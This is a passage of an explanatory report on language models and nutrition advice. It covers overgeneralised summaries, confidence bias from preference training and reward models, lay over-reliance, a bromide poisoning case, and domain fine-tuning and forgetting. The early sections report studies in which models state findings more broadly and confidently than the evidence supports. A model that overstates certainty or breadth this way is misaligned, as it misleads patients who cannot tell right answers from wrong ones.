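Models may also learn mostly from abstracts, because many full papers are behind paywalls. Doctors have a similar problem. Yun and colleagues cite a finding that clinicians are 2.4 times as likely to read an abstract as a full article. But lack of access doesn't seem to be the main cause of overgeneralisation, because models also overgeneralise when they have the whole paper. When Peters and Chin-Yee had three models summarise 100 full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 6.72 times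 as high in the summaries as in the articles.

Full papers probably matter more for critical appraisal. Abstracts rarely have room to explain how the researchers measured diet or which confounders they adjusted for, so a model that has only the abstract usually can't assess those choices.

### Training that rewards confident answers

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that models learn to overstate because the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, but they did not test this. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models, as they would expect if its developer had not yet refined it using people's reactions. But this is a single model, and a preview has normally had some preference training too. The two newer Claude models were finished products and overgeneralised no more than ChatGPT-4.5.

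*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested part of the hypothesis by comparing models before and after preference training. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed doubt, with phrases such as "I think", more often than certainty, with phrases such as "I'm certain". After preference training, the pattern reversed. A version of GPT-3 with only supervised fine-tuning still expressed doubt more often, which suggests that preference training caused the change.

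The bias also appears in reward models, which stand in for human judges during training. The one tested in *Relying on the Unreliable* gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to expressions of certainty and −1.86 to expressions of doubt. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model it tested favoured answers stated with high confidence.

People's own preferences are much weaker. In the human ratings examined in *Relying on the Unreliable*, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0% of the rejected answers and 4.5% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected answers, so the raters mildly disliked doubt but did not favour certainty.

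*Generics in science communication* asked people how to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the first version 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's choices were closer to people's. The result counts against the idea that people simply want sweeping claims, though they may choose differently when comparing two long answers than when asked about a single sentence.

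Reward models may therefore exaggerate small biases in the ratings. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. One specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and diabetes risk, while its vague counterpart says that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". The pairs that differed in vagueness mostly answered questions about language-processing research, and on these the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time.

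Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature was rejected. Disagreement over vagueness fell by about 23 percentage points, and the models' scores on a general test hardly changed. This supports changing the rewards as a remedy, but the experiment did not show that a chatbot trained with the corrected reward models writes narrower summaries.

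Most of this evidence is about confidence, which is different from breadth. "Oats definitely lowered cholesterol in these 60 adults" is confident but narrow, while "oats may lower cholesterol" is cautious but broad. Good experimental evidence supports the claim that preference training made some older models sound more certain. The claim that it also makes them overgeneralise scientific findings is a reasonable conjecture. Preference training doesn't seem to explain the weakness in judging research designs, since Ho and colleagues found nearly identical results for versions of Qwen3.5 with and without instruction tuning.

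### Experience of measurement and patients

A dietitian who has watched people fill in food questionnaires knows where they hesitate, guess or leave things out. A language model has only what people have written about this. If models make mistakes because they lack such experience, the mistakes should be about things that specialists rarely write down, and more text of the usual kind should not help. Lack of experience is the most speculative of the causes. GPT-6.1 Sol resolved most of the guideline conflicts without it, so a model can do a good deal of dietary planning from text alone. But those cases were invented and included all the relevant details in writing, whereas in a real consultation the dietitian also has to notice what the patient hasn't mentioned.

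### Finding the cause of one error

Ruling out explanations can narrow down the cause of an error. GPT-6 Luna set a target of 1,500 kcal a day for a woman with obesity and kidney disease, which was too low. Neither missing details nor bad arithmetic explains the mistake. The minimum energy intake for kidney disease may be a rare fact that the model could not recall, or the model may have been able to recall it but followed ordinary weight-loss advice instead.

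A tester could first ask the model for that minimum without mentioning this patient. If it answers incorrectly, the tester should add the guideline to its input. If it answers correctly, the tester could return to the patient and tell the model to check for conflicts between her guidelines before setting a target. A correct target would mean the model had the ability and needed only a better instruction. If it still recommended 1,500 kcal, neither the document nor the instruction would be enough. The developer would then have to train it on cases where guidelines conflict, and a dietitian would need to check its plans until that worked.

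## How users judge and rely on the answers

A dietitian would notice that GPT-6 Luna's 1,500 kcal target was too low, but the patient would probably see an ordinary weight-loss plan and follow it. The harm an error does depends partly on who reads the answer and what they do next.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that an answer, or the model that wrote it, is right. Reliance is acting on the answer, for example by changing what one eats. Someone who can't afford a dietitian may follow a chatbot's advice despite doubting it, and other people may believe the advice without acting on it.

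Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right. If a person thinks each of 100 answers is 80% likely to be right, about 80 of them should be. But a person whose trust is perfectly calibrated may still not know which answers to reject. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time, they could simply give every answer an 80% chance of being right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls the ability to pick out the wrong answers "discrimination".

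The table shows what can happen when a vegan asks a chatbot about vitamin B12.

| | The user accepts the answer | The user rejects the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right answer:** take a supplement or eat fortified foods | The user gets enough B12. | The user ignores good advice and may become deficient (under-reliance). |
| **Wrong answer:** seaweed provides enough | The user may become deficient (over-reliance). | The user avoids the mistake. |

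General suspicion makes users reject more answers, whether correct or incorrect. This prevents some over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Users can reduce both only by getting better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

### What people say in surveys

KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. Of the 29% who had used AI for advice about their physical health in the past year, 69% trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of everyone else. A single survey can't show whether using AI raises people's trust in it or whether people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

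Users who answered "a fair amount" may still have doubts. In the same survey, 92% of these users were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers about physical health, but only 19% were very satisfied. Healthcare Dive reports an earlier Pew Research Center poll in which only 18% rated chatbots as extremely or very accurate, though nearly half found them very convenient. Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that people who use chatbots for health information generally consider the information useful. Many users seem to value the answers without being very confident in them.

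The surveys have less data on reliance. KFF found that 58% of those who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but this figure doesn't show how many of the others acted on what they read. About one in five people who used AI for physical or mental health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and they may rely on answers they don't fully believe. Diet is one of the most common subjects. According to HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information*, 59% of people who had recently used AI for health information had asked about nutrition or exercise.

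None of these polls compared people's trust with the accuracy of the answers they received, so the polls can't show whether 69% is too high or too low. Experiments can make that comparison because the researchers know which answers are right.

### Inaccurate answers and lay readers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compares doctors' answers to 150 questions on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, with GPT-3's answers to the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy. About 100 members of the public then rated a selection of answers without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written them.

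| Source of the answer | Readers who judged it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers rated the low-accuracy answers only slightly below the high-accuracy ones and about the same as the doctors' answers. Differences in their willingness to follow the advice were not statistically significant. In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, as expected by chance. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

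A response in the "low accuracy" group was not necessarily wrong. Each physician answered "yes", "maybe" or "no", and three "maybe" answers and one "yes" were enough to put a response in that group. The 87% is therefore not the share of people who accepted a false statement. Participants were also imagining themselves as patients, so the last column shows what they thought they would do, which may differ from what they would do with their own health at stake.

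The result of the comparison with doctors probably depends more on how clearly the answers were written than on their medical content. The doctors' answers were short forum replies, some of them garbled, and readers found them harder to understand than GPT-3's. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to apply to newer models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but laypeople are no better at noticing the rest.

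### Long explanations and misplaced confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. They showed 301 Americans questions on academic subjects and trivia, with answers and explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also recorded each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which users normally don't see.

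AUC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore held information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

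In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was. For GPT-3.5, people's confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they expected to do well on the topic themselves.

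Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people consistently overestimate the models' accuracy. The size of the overestimate is less certain than its existence, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so someone who expected a model's usual accuracy would have been too optimistic. This choice of questions does not so easily explain why people were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

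After judging each multiple-choice answer, participants chose their own, which shows reliance as well as trust. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. The reported averages are enough to fill in the two-by-two table approximately:

| Out of 100 answers | Participant agreed | Participant chose differently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model was right | about 42 | about 7 |
| Model was wrong | about 40 | about 11 |

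Over-reliance was a much larger problem than under-reliance. Participants accepted about 40 wrong answers and rejected 7 right ones. But overruling the model did not improve accuracy. When participants overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. They were slightly more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones, but they often replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one.

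### Specialists as judges

Specialists have the knowledge that these participants lacked, but when they rate an answer they still judge how it reads as well as whether it is true. In *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses*, Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson (2026) took 100 questions that registered dietitians had answered on public websites and put them to ChatGPT-4o in September 2024. Practising dietitians then rated both sets of answers without knowing the source.

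ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.48 out of 5 for quality, compared with 2.56 for the dietitians' answers. For empathy, ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.62 and the dietitians' averaged 3.21. The raters gave 96% of ChatGPT's answers a quality score of at least 4, compared with 3% of the dietitians'. The two sets of answers were about the same length, so length doesn't explain the gap.

The gap is suspiciously large, and the study's design may explain some of it. Four dietitians rated all of ChatGPT's answers, and four others rated all of the human ones. If the second group was stricter, the human answers would score lower even if they were just as good. Collecting hundreds of ratings doesn't fix this, because only four people rated each set. The definition of quality also combined clinical accuracy with clarity and usefulness, and nobody recorded factual errors. The human answers were quick replies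 that dietitians had written for a website, without a comparison in mind. The experiment is good evidence that dietitians like how ChatGPT-4o answers common questions, but it can't show that its answers contained fewer mistakes.

Specialists can also be too harsh. Shekar and colleagues had physicians rate GPT-3's answers alongside the HealthTap doctors' answers. Six physicians who did not know the source rated the two about equally, while three who knew it rated GPT-3's answers significantly lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Part of this gap may reflect individual differences between the physicians in the two groups, but it suggests that some specialists mark down an answer because a machine wrote it.

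Neither of these experiments tested the common and plausible assumption that trust falls once a user has seen a model make a mistake. Shekar and colleagues changed what physicians knew about the source, and Ayres and colleagues recorded no errors that could have affected later ratings. A proper test would show specialists a series of answers, with an obvious error early in the series for half of the specialists, and compare how many of the later, correct answers each group accepted.

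Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable, since the error is evidence about the model, but it is hard to know how far to extend that distrust. The unsafe answers about vegetarian diets that Zhou and colleagues found were concentrated on a few questions, so a mistake about B12 is a good reason to check other answers about nutrient sources and a weaker reason to doubt the rest. GPT-6 Luna's plan for the woman with kidney disease had the right protein limit but a bad energy target, so a dietitian who rejected the whole plan would lose a correct recommendation.

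### One sentence, several readings

Readers can also disagree about what an answer means. *Generics in science communication* tested how 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees interpreted 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Different participants saw each conclusion as a generic statement, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They rated from 1 to 5 how many people each conclusion applied to and how credible it was. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

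The table shows how far each group's ratings of the generic versions differed from the laypeople's.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Other scientists | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Biomedical researchers and psychologists read the same sentence more narrowly than laypeople did, and the models rated it as broader than laypeople did. A specialist who reads "statins reduce cardiovascular events" in a chatbot's summary may take it to mean "in the patients studied". A layperson is less likely to, so the summary can mislead them even if it wouldn't mislead the specialist.

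*Generics in science communication* attributes the difference to knowledge of the field, because other scientists did not differ significantly from laypeople. This inference is weak because the other scientists' ratings were also lower than laypeople's, and there were so few of these scientists that the study could easily have missed a real difference. No one established what the correct ratings were, either. Many trials support the claim about statins, so a low credibility rating for it may reflect excessive doubt.

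Wording affected the ratings too. Across all groups, people and models rated past-tense conclusions as 0.36 points less widely applicable than generic ones, and very slightly more credible, by 0.05 points. A model would therefore lose little or no credibility by reporting what a study "found" in the people it covered. Hedged conclusions scored lower on both applicability and credibility. In the free-text answers, participants objected particularly to "might", and one said that such a conclusion "doesn't need any study at all".

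### The man who replaced table salt

The most widely reported case of harm from a chatbot's dietary advice is that of a 60-year-old American man. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes how he came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations and tried to escape. Tests eventually found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre of his blood, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. Too much bromide, once a common sedative, causes psychiatric symptoms, a condition called bromism. He recovered over a three-week stay in hospital.

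The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The blood test shows that the man was poisoned, but the chatbot's role is known only from his own account, because Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the conversation. They infer from the dates that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They say he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". They can't tell whether he mentioned food, or whether the reply contained a warning that he ignored.

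They asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride could be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The model could therefore produce such an answer, but the man may have read something different, since replies vary and depend on the earlier conversation.

The case is hard to place in the two-by-two table for the same reason. Bromide may have been a fair answer if he asked a general chemistry question and then misapplied the answer, but it was a dangerous error if he asked about his diet. He clearly relied on the answer either way, because he ate bromide for months. But he had already planned to eliminate chloride, and no one can know whether he would have found bromide, or something else, without ChatGPT. A dietitian would have questioned the plan before discussing substitutes. A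 single case also can't show how often such things happen.

### Warnings, expressed doubt and citations

In its terms of use, quoted in Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells people not to rely on the output as a sole source. This general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, so even users who remember it can't use it to decide which ones to reject. A specific warning that sodium bromide is poisonous to eat would have been far more useful. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, which at least gives them a next step.

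A label saying that an answer comes from an AI is another general signal, and it worked badly in one experiment. Shekar and colleagues randomly told people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers less under the AI label than under the doctor label, but the label made no significant difference to their trust in the low-accuracy answers. Only about 33 people saw each label, so the experiment could have missed a modest drop in trust in the low-accuracy answers.

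People judge a model's answers more accurately when its wording reflects its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had models write versions of each explanation that sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure, and kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

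Their own answers, however, were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know the right one. They could not act on their doubt, because they had to pick an option and had nobody to ask. A patient who reads "I am not sure that this protein limit is right for you" can ring a dietitian before changing anything. Matched wording might therefore improve decisions outside the laboratory, but this experiment only shows that it improves judgements of the answers.

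How well this can work also depends on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reviews earlier tests on realistic factual questions and finds that AUC values for models' confidence, which measure this ability, cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could reduce its error rate to 5% only by withholding more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, fewer than 38 of the original 75 right ones would remain, along with about two wrong ones. A chatbot that flagged the same answers as doubtful, instead of withholding them, would cast doubt on a lot of good advice.

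Citations may help with this because they let readers check an answer for themselves. Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Shekar and colleagues tested them, so the case for them here is an inference. A citation can improve a decision if the reader opens the source, understands it and notices when it doesn't support the answer. For a reader who does none of this, it can only make the answer look better supported. An answer that links to a genuine paper can still be wrong. Some of the web-searching agents that Jung and colleagues examined gave effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. A dietitian with the paper open could find that mistake in a few minutes, but most patients would not know which number to look for.

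## What domain fine-tuning changes in a model

Many readers can't identify a model's wrong answers, so a model that gives fewer of them would help. Domain fine-tuning is one way to attempt this. The fine-tuned model's gains and losses relative to its base model depend on the training method and the training material.

### Three training methods

Continued pretraining repeats the first stage of training with raw text from one field, such as nutrition journals. The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

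loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the text "oats lower cholesterol", the token "cholesterol" adds 2.30 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.10, and 0.69 if training raises that probability to 0.50. The formula does not distinguish careful sentences from sweeping ones, so a model trained on abstracts full of generic statements will probably write more of them.

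This method needs a lot of text. The two earlier medical projects listed in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) used 14.9 billion and 46.7 billion tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning uses essentially the same loss, but the loss measures only the probability the model assigns to the supplied answer to a question. The datasets are much smaller. For example, *Fine-Tuning Medical Language Models for Enhanced Long-Contextual Understanding and Domain Expertise* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports training models on 10,000 to 200,000 medical question-and-answer pairs. The difficulty is that someone has to write or collect good answers.

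Reinforcement learning on checkable questions needs only the questions and a way to mark the answers. The model writes several attempts at each question, and a program marks them right or wrong. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the loss in a form equivalent to this:

loss = −average of A(x, y) × ln p(y | x)

Here x is a question, y is an answer the model wrote, and A is the answer's advantage, which compares its reward with those of the other answers to the same question. If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Before any rescaling, the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training therefore makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method can make a model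 produce a right answer more often, but it can't easily teach a fact that the model never produces.

In nutrition, the method suits questions such as how much energy a menu contains. To teach a model how far to trust a cohort study, a developer would need to use specialists' judgements, for example in preference training.

### Training less than 1% of the weights

Any of these methods can adjust all of a model's weights, which is called full fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper alternative that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates* (2024) gives the addition to a matrix with n rows and m columns as

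ΔW = B × A

where B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and m columns. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than n or m. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 numbers each, so the developer trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the total. Their product still changes the whole matrix, but only in a limited range of patterns.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Standard LoRA learned substantially less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's other abilities. The changes made by full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times as high as typical LoRA settings allow.

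More recent guidance is more favourable to low-rank adaptation. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* cites 2025 research from Thinking Machines Lab in which well-configured low-rank adaptation matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computing. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* adds that the two methods are equivalent for reinforcement learning even at small ranks, because such training requires very little capacity. A small update is therefore probably enough to change how a model answers, but less likely to be enough to absorb billions of tokens of new medical text.

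Low-rank adaptation doesn't completely prevent forgetting. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that it adds prominent new directions to the weight matrices, whereas full fine-tuning does not. They changed the strength of these directions after training and traced most of the forgetting to them.

### Whether new facts displace old ones

One experiment suggests that fine-tuning a model on thousands of questions with correct answers, for example to teach it nutrition, can make it less accurate about things it could already answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on simple facts such as where a place is or who founded a company. They asked for each fact 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and called the fact unknown if the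 model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it did learn them, it made more mistakes on test questions about other facts. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K is the share of the training set consisting of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown and the model learns all of it, the last term costs about 4 percentage points. With such a set, accuracy actually fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% once the model had learned everything. The damage was much greater after prolonged training on unknown facts alone. The model then answered only 56% of the test questions it had reliably got right before fine-tuning, compared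 with 96% when training stopped early.

Training on facts that the model got right some of the time was the most useful, giving an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% from training on facts it always got right. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts. They tested only one model, with short answers, but later work supports much of this.

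*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 8 billion weights. Accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It did not fall when the training set contained only known facts, so the new facts caused the drop.

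Fine-tuning on new facts may make a model less accurate on old ones because training on unknown answers teaches it to guess, or because it runs out of capacity to store facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested both explanations by teaching a model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. If guessing or lack of capacity were the cause, the two drops should have been similar. Interference is more likely, meaning that learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes what the model outputs for Milan. Names that were part realistic and part code lowered accuracy by an intermediate amount, which fits this explanation.

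If interference works the same way in nutrition, new facts about vitamin K2 could disturb what a model has stored about vitamin K1. These experiments did not test that, and they used much simpler facts than the findings of a diet study.

Some of this damage is avoidable. In self-distillation, the developer saves a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalises later versions for departing from the copy's predictions. This reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. Kaplan and colleagues also tried training only the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. The model learned the question format and kept its old facts, but learned only 1% of the new ones. Learning the format of an answer is therefore partly separate from learning the facts in it. Low-rank adaptation is known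 for causing less forgetting, but it was much less protective than self-distillation in this setting, so that reputation may not hold for stored facts.

### Training only on what the model can recall

If training on unfamiliar answers causes the problem, a developer can remove the parts the model doesn't know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) split 3,468 training answers into separate claims. A second model wrote five questions about each claim that required knowledge, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. The second model then rewrote the training answers without the unknown claims.

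The table shows results for Qwen 3 4B, fine-tuned on the original or the rewritten answers. Each test asked about 500 subjects.

| Test | Training answers | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, places and other subjects | Original | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 |
| | Rewritten | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 |
| Biographies | Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
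| | Rewritten | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

The model became more reliable largely because it attempted less. It refused to write half of the biographies and made about half as many supported claims. Becker and colleagues report that nearly all the refusals concerned subjects on which the ordinary fine-tuned model had made false claims, so they were mostly appropriate. For a patient asking about an unusual diet, a refusal is usually better than an invented answer. But this method is designed to avoid adding knowledge, so it can't supply the specialist findings that the base model lacks.

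### Teaching a model new documents

A field's newest or rarest findings may appear in only a few papers, and training directly on those papers works badly. Yang, Band and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. The model answered 39.5% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly without further training, and did worse after continued pretraining on the texts themselves.

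Yang, Band and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in each text and write many passages about how these were related. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million without deliberately adding new information. Training on the passages raised accuracy to 56.2%. Retrieval without this training did better, at 60.4%, and retrieval with the trained model reached 62.6%. The researchers suggest that a model needs to be trained on a fact expressed in many ways before it can use it.

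In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of restating documents. In their own method, a model proposes ways to study a document, such as putting its events on a timeline or connecting it to related facts, then writes a new text for each. The table shows the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly.

| Material | Obscure facts from Wikipedia | Questions on company finances |
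| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 7% | 6% |
| Documents repeated | 16% | 10% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 18% |
| Questions and answers | 48% | 17% |
| Study texts | 66% | 25% |
| No further training, but the document in the input | 66% | 44% |

Study texts worked as well as having the document to hand for isolated facts, but much worse for the financial questions, some of which required reasoning as well as recall. Nutrition has both kinds of question. The vitamin B12 content of a food is an isolated fact, whereas deciding whether a trial contradicts a cohort study requires comparing details from both papers.

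In *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two models with 8 billion weights learned from a mixture of restated documents and questions with explained answers. The trained models beat retrieval in five of six comparisons across stories, medical records and financial reports. The margin was small. On the stories, one version of the method scored 67.0%, against about 65.3% for retrieval. Combining training with retrieval worked better, with an average relative gain of 9.1% over retrieval alone.

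One of these experiments helps separate learning facts from learning to use them. Han and colleagues trained a model on restated stories together with questions about medical records. It did better on the stories than a model trained only on restated stories, even though the medical questions contained no facts about the stories. The model must have learned something more general from the questions, probably how to recall a fact and reason from it. Training on questions about the stories helped even more, so those questions also taught some facts.

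These results seem to conflict with the finding that new facts are hard to learn and harmful, but the training was very different. Gekhman and colleagues gave the model one short question and answer per fact. Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words from their documents and mixed in 10% general text to protect the model's other abilities. Enough varied text can therefore add facts to a model, but Han and colleagues estimate that to match retrieval, a model with 14 billion weights needs 102 times as much synthetic text as there was in the original documents, and one with 1.7 billion needs 813 times as much.

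Developers have begun to use the technique in specialised sciences. *EVE* (2026), a project to build a model for Earth observation, generates training documents with the method of Lin and colleagues. In nutrition, the technique would carry an extra risk, because a language model writes the training text and models tend to broaden findings when they summarise research. If that model changed "lowered cholesterol in adults over 60" to "lowers cholesterol" in hundreds of passages, training could teach the new model the broader claim. Specialists would need to check a sample of the passages against the original papers.

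### What a model forgets

An average score can hide forgetting. If a model loses 50 right answers and gains 50 others, its score stays the same, but a user who needed one of the lost answers is worse off. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers question by question and corrected for lucky guesses. They found that Qwen2.5 models forgot a low to moderate amount after continued pretraining on code or mathematics. Larger models forgot less, and the mathematics models forgot more than the code models. The specialised training seldom improved answers in other fields.

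A model can give wrong answers after fine-tuning without having lost the relevant knowledge. Harmon and colleagues noticed that a coding model asked about a US president could reply and then continue with computer code, which made its answer hard to extract. The model had become worse at following instructions, which made it appear to have less knowledge than it did.

Something similar may explain one medical model's very low score. Yang, Wang and colleagues gave models questions from Chinese medical examinations, along with the information needed to answer each one. General-purpose models scored between 38% and 76%, while HuatuoGPT-II, a medical model that does well on ordinary medical tests, scored 4.7%. Random guessing would normally score higher on single-answer questions, so the model probably often failed to reply in the required form. Further training on general questions raised its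 score by 13.5 points.

They also fine-tuned Qwen1.5-7B on different mixtures. It scored 63.0% with nine parts general data to one part medical data, and 59.7% with the proportions reversed. This modest difference matters to anyone who plans to combine fine-tuning with retrieval, because the examination and retrieval both depend on a model's ability to use text in its input.

The training method also seems to affect forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. With reinforcement learning, the model improved on these tasks and its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar improvements but lowered the unrelated scores, especially after training on mathematics. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in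 both Llama and Qwen models.

Both groups attribute the difference to who writes the training answers. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so it moves towards right answers that were already fairly probable. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates someone else's wording, which may be far from what it would have written. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far the fine-tuned model's answers to the new questions had moved from the base model's, and this distance accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-classification experiment, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct answers closest to the original model's. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the training answers than on the algorithm.

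*RAFT* (2026) applies the same idea to domain fine-tuning. It rewrites specialists' answers in a style closer to the model's own and keeps only the rewrites that preserve the original meaning. This check is essential for a nutrition model, because a rewrite that drops "may" or "in adults over 60" would defeat the purpose of using specialists.

The advantage of reinforcement learning has limits. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on scientific questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of its internal circuits but learned the task more slowly. Harmon and colleagues studied finished models from several developers and saw similar forgetting after both kinds of training. Those models also differed in their data and training time, which could have hidden a difference that is clear in a controlled experiment.

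### A medical model and medical jargon

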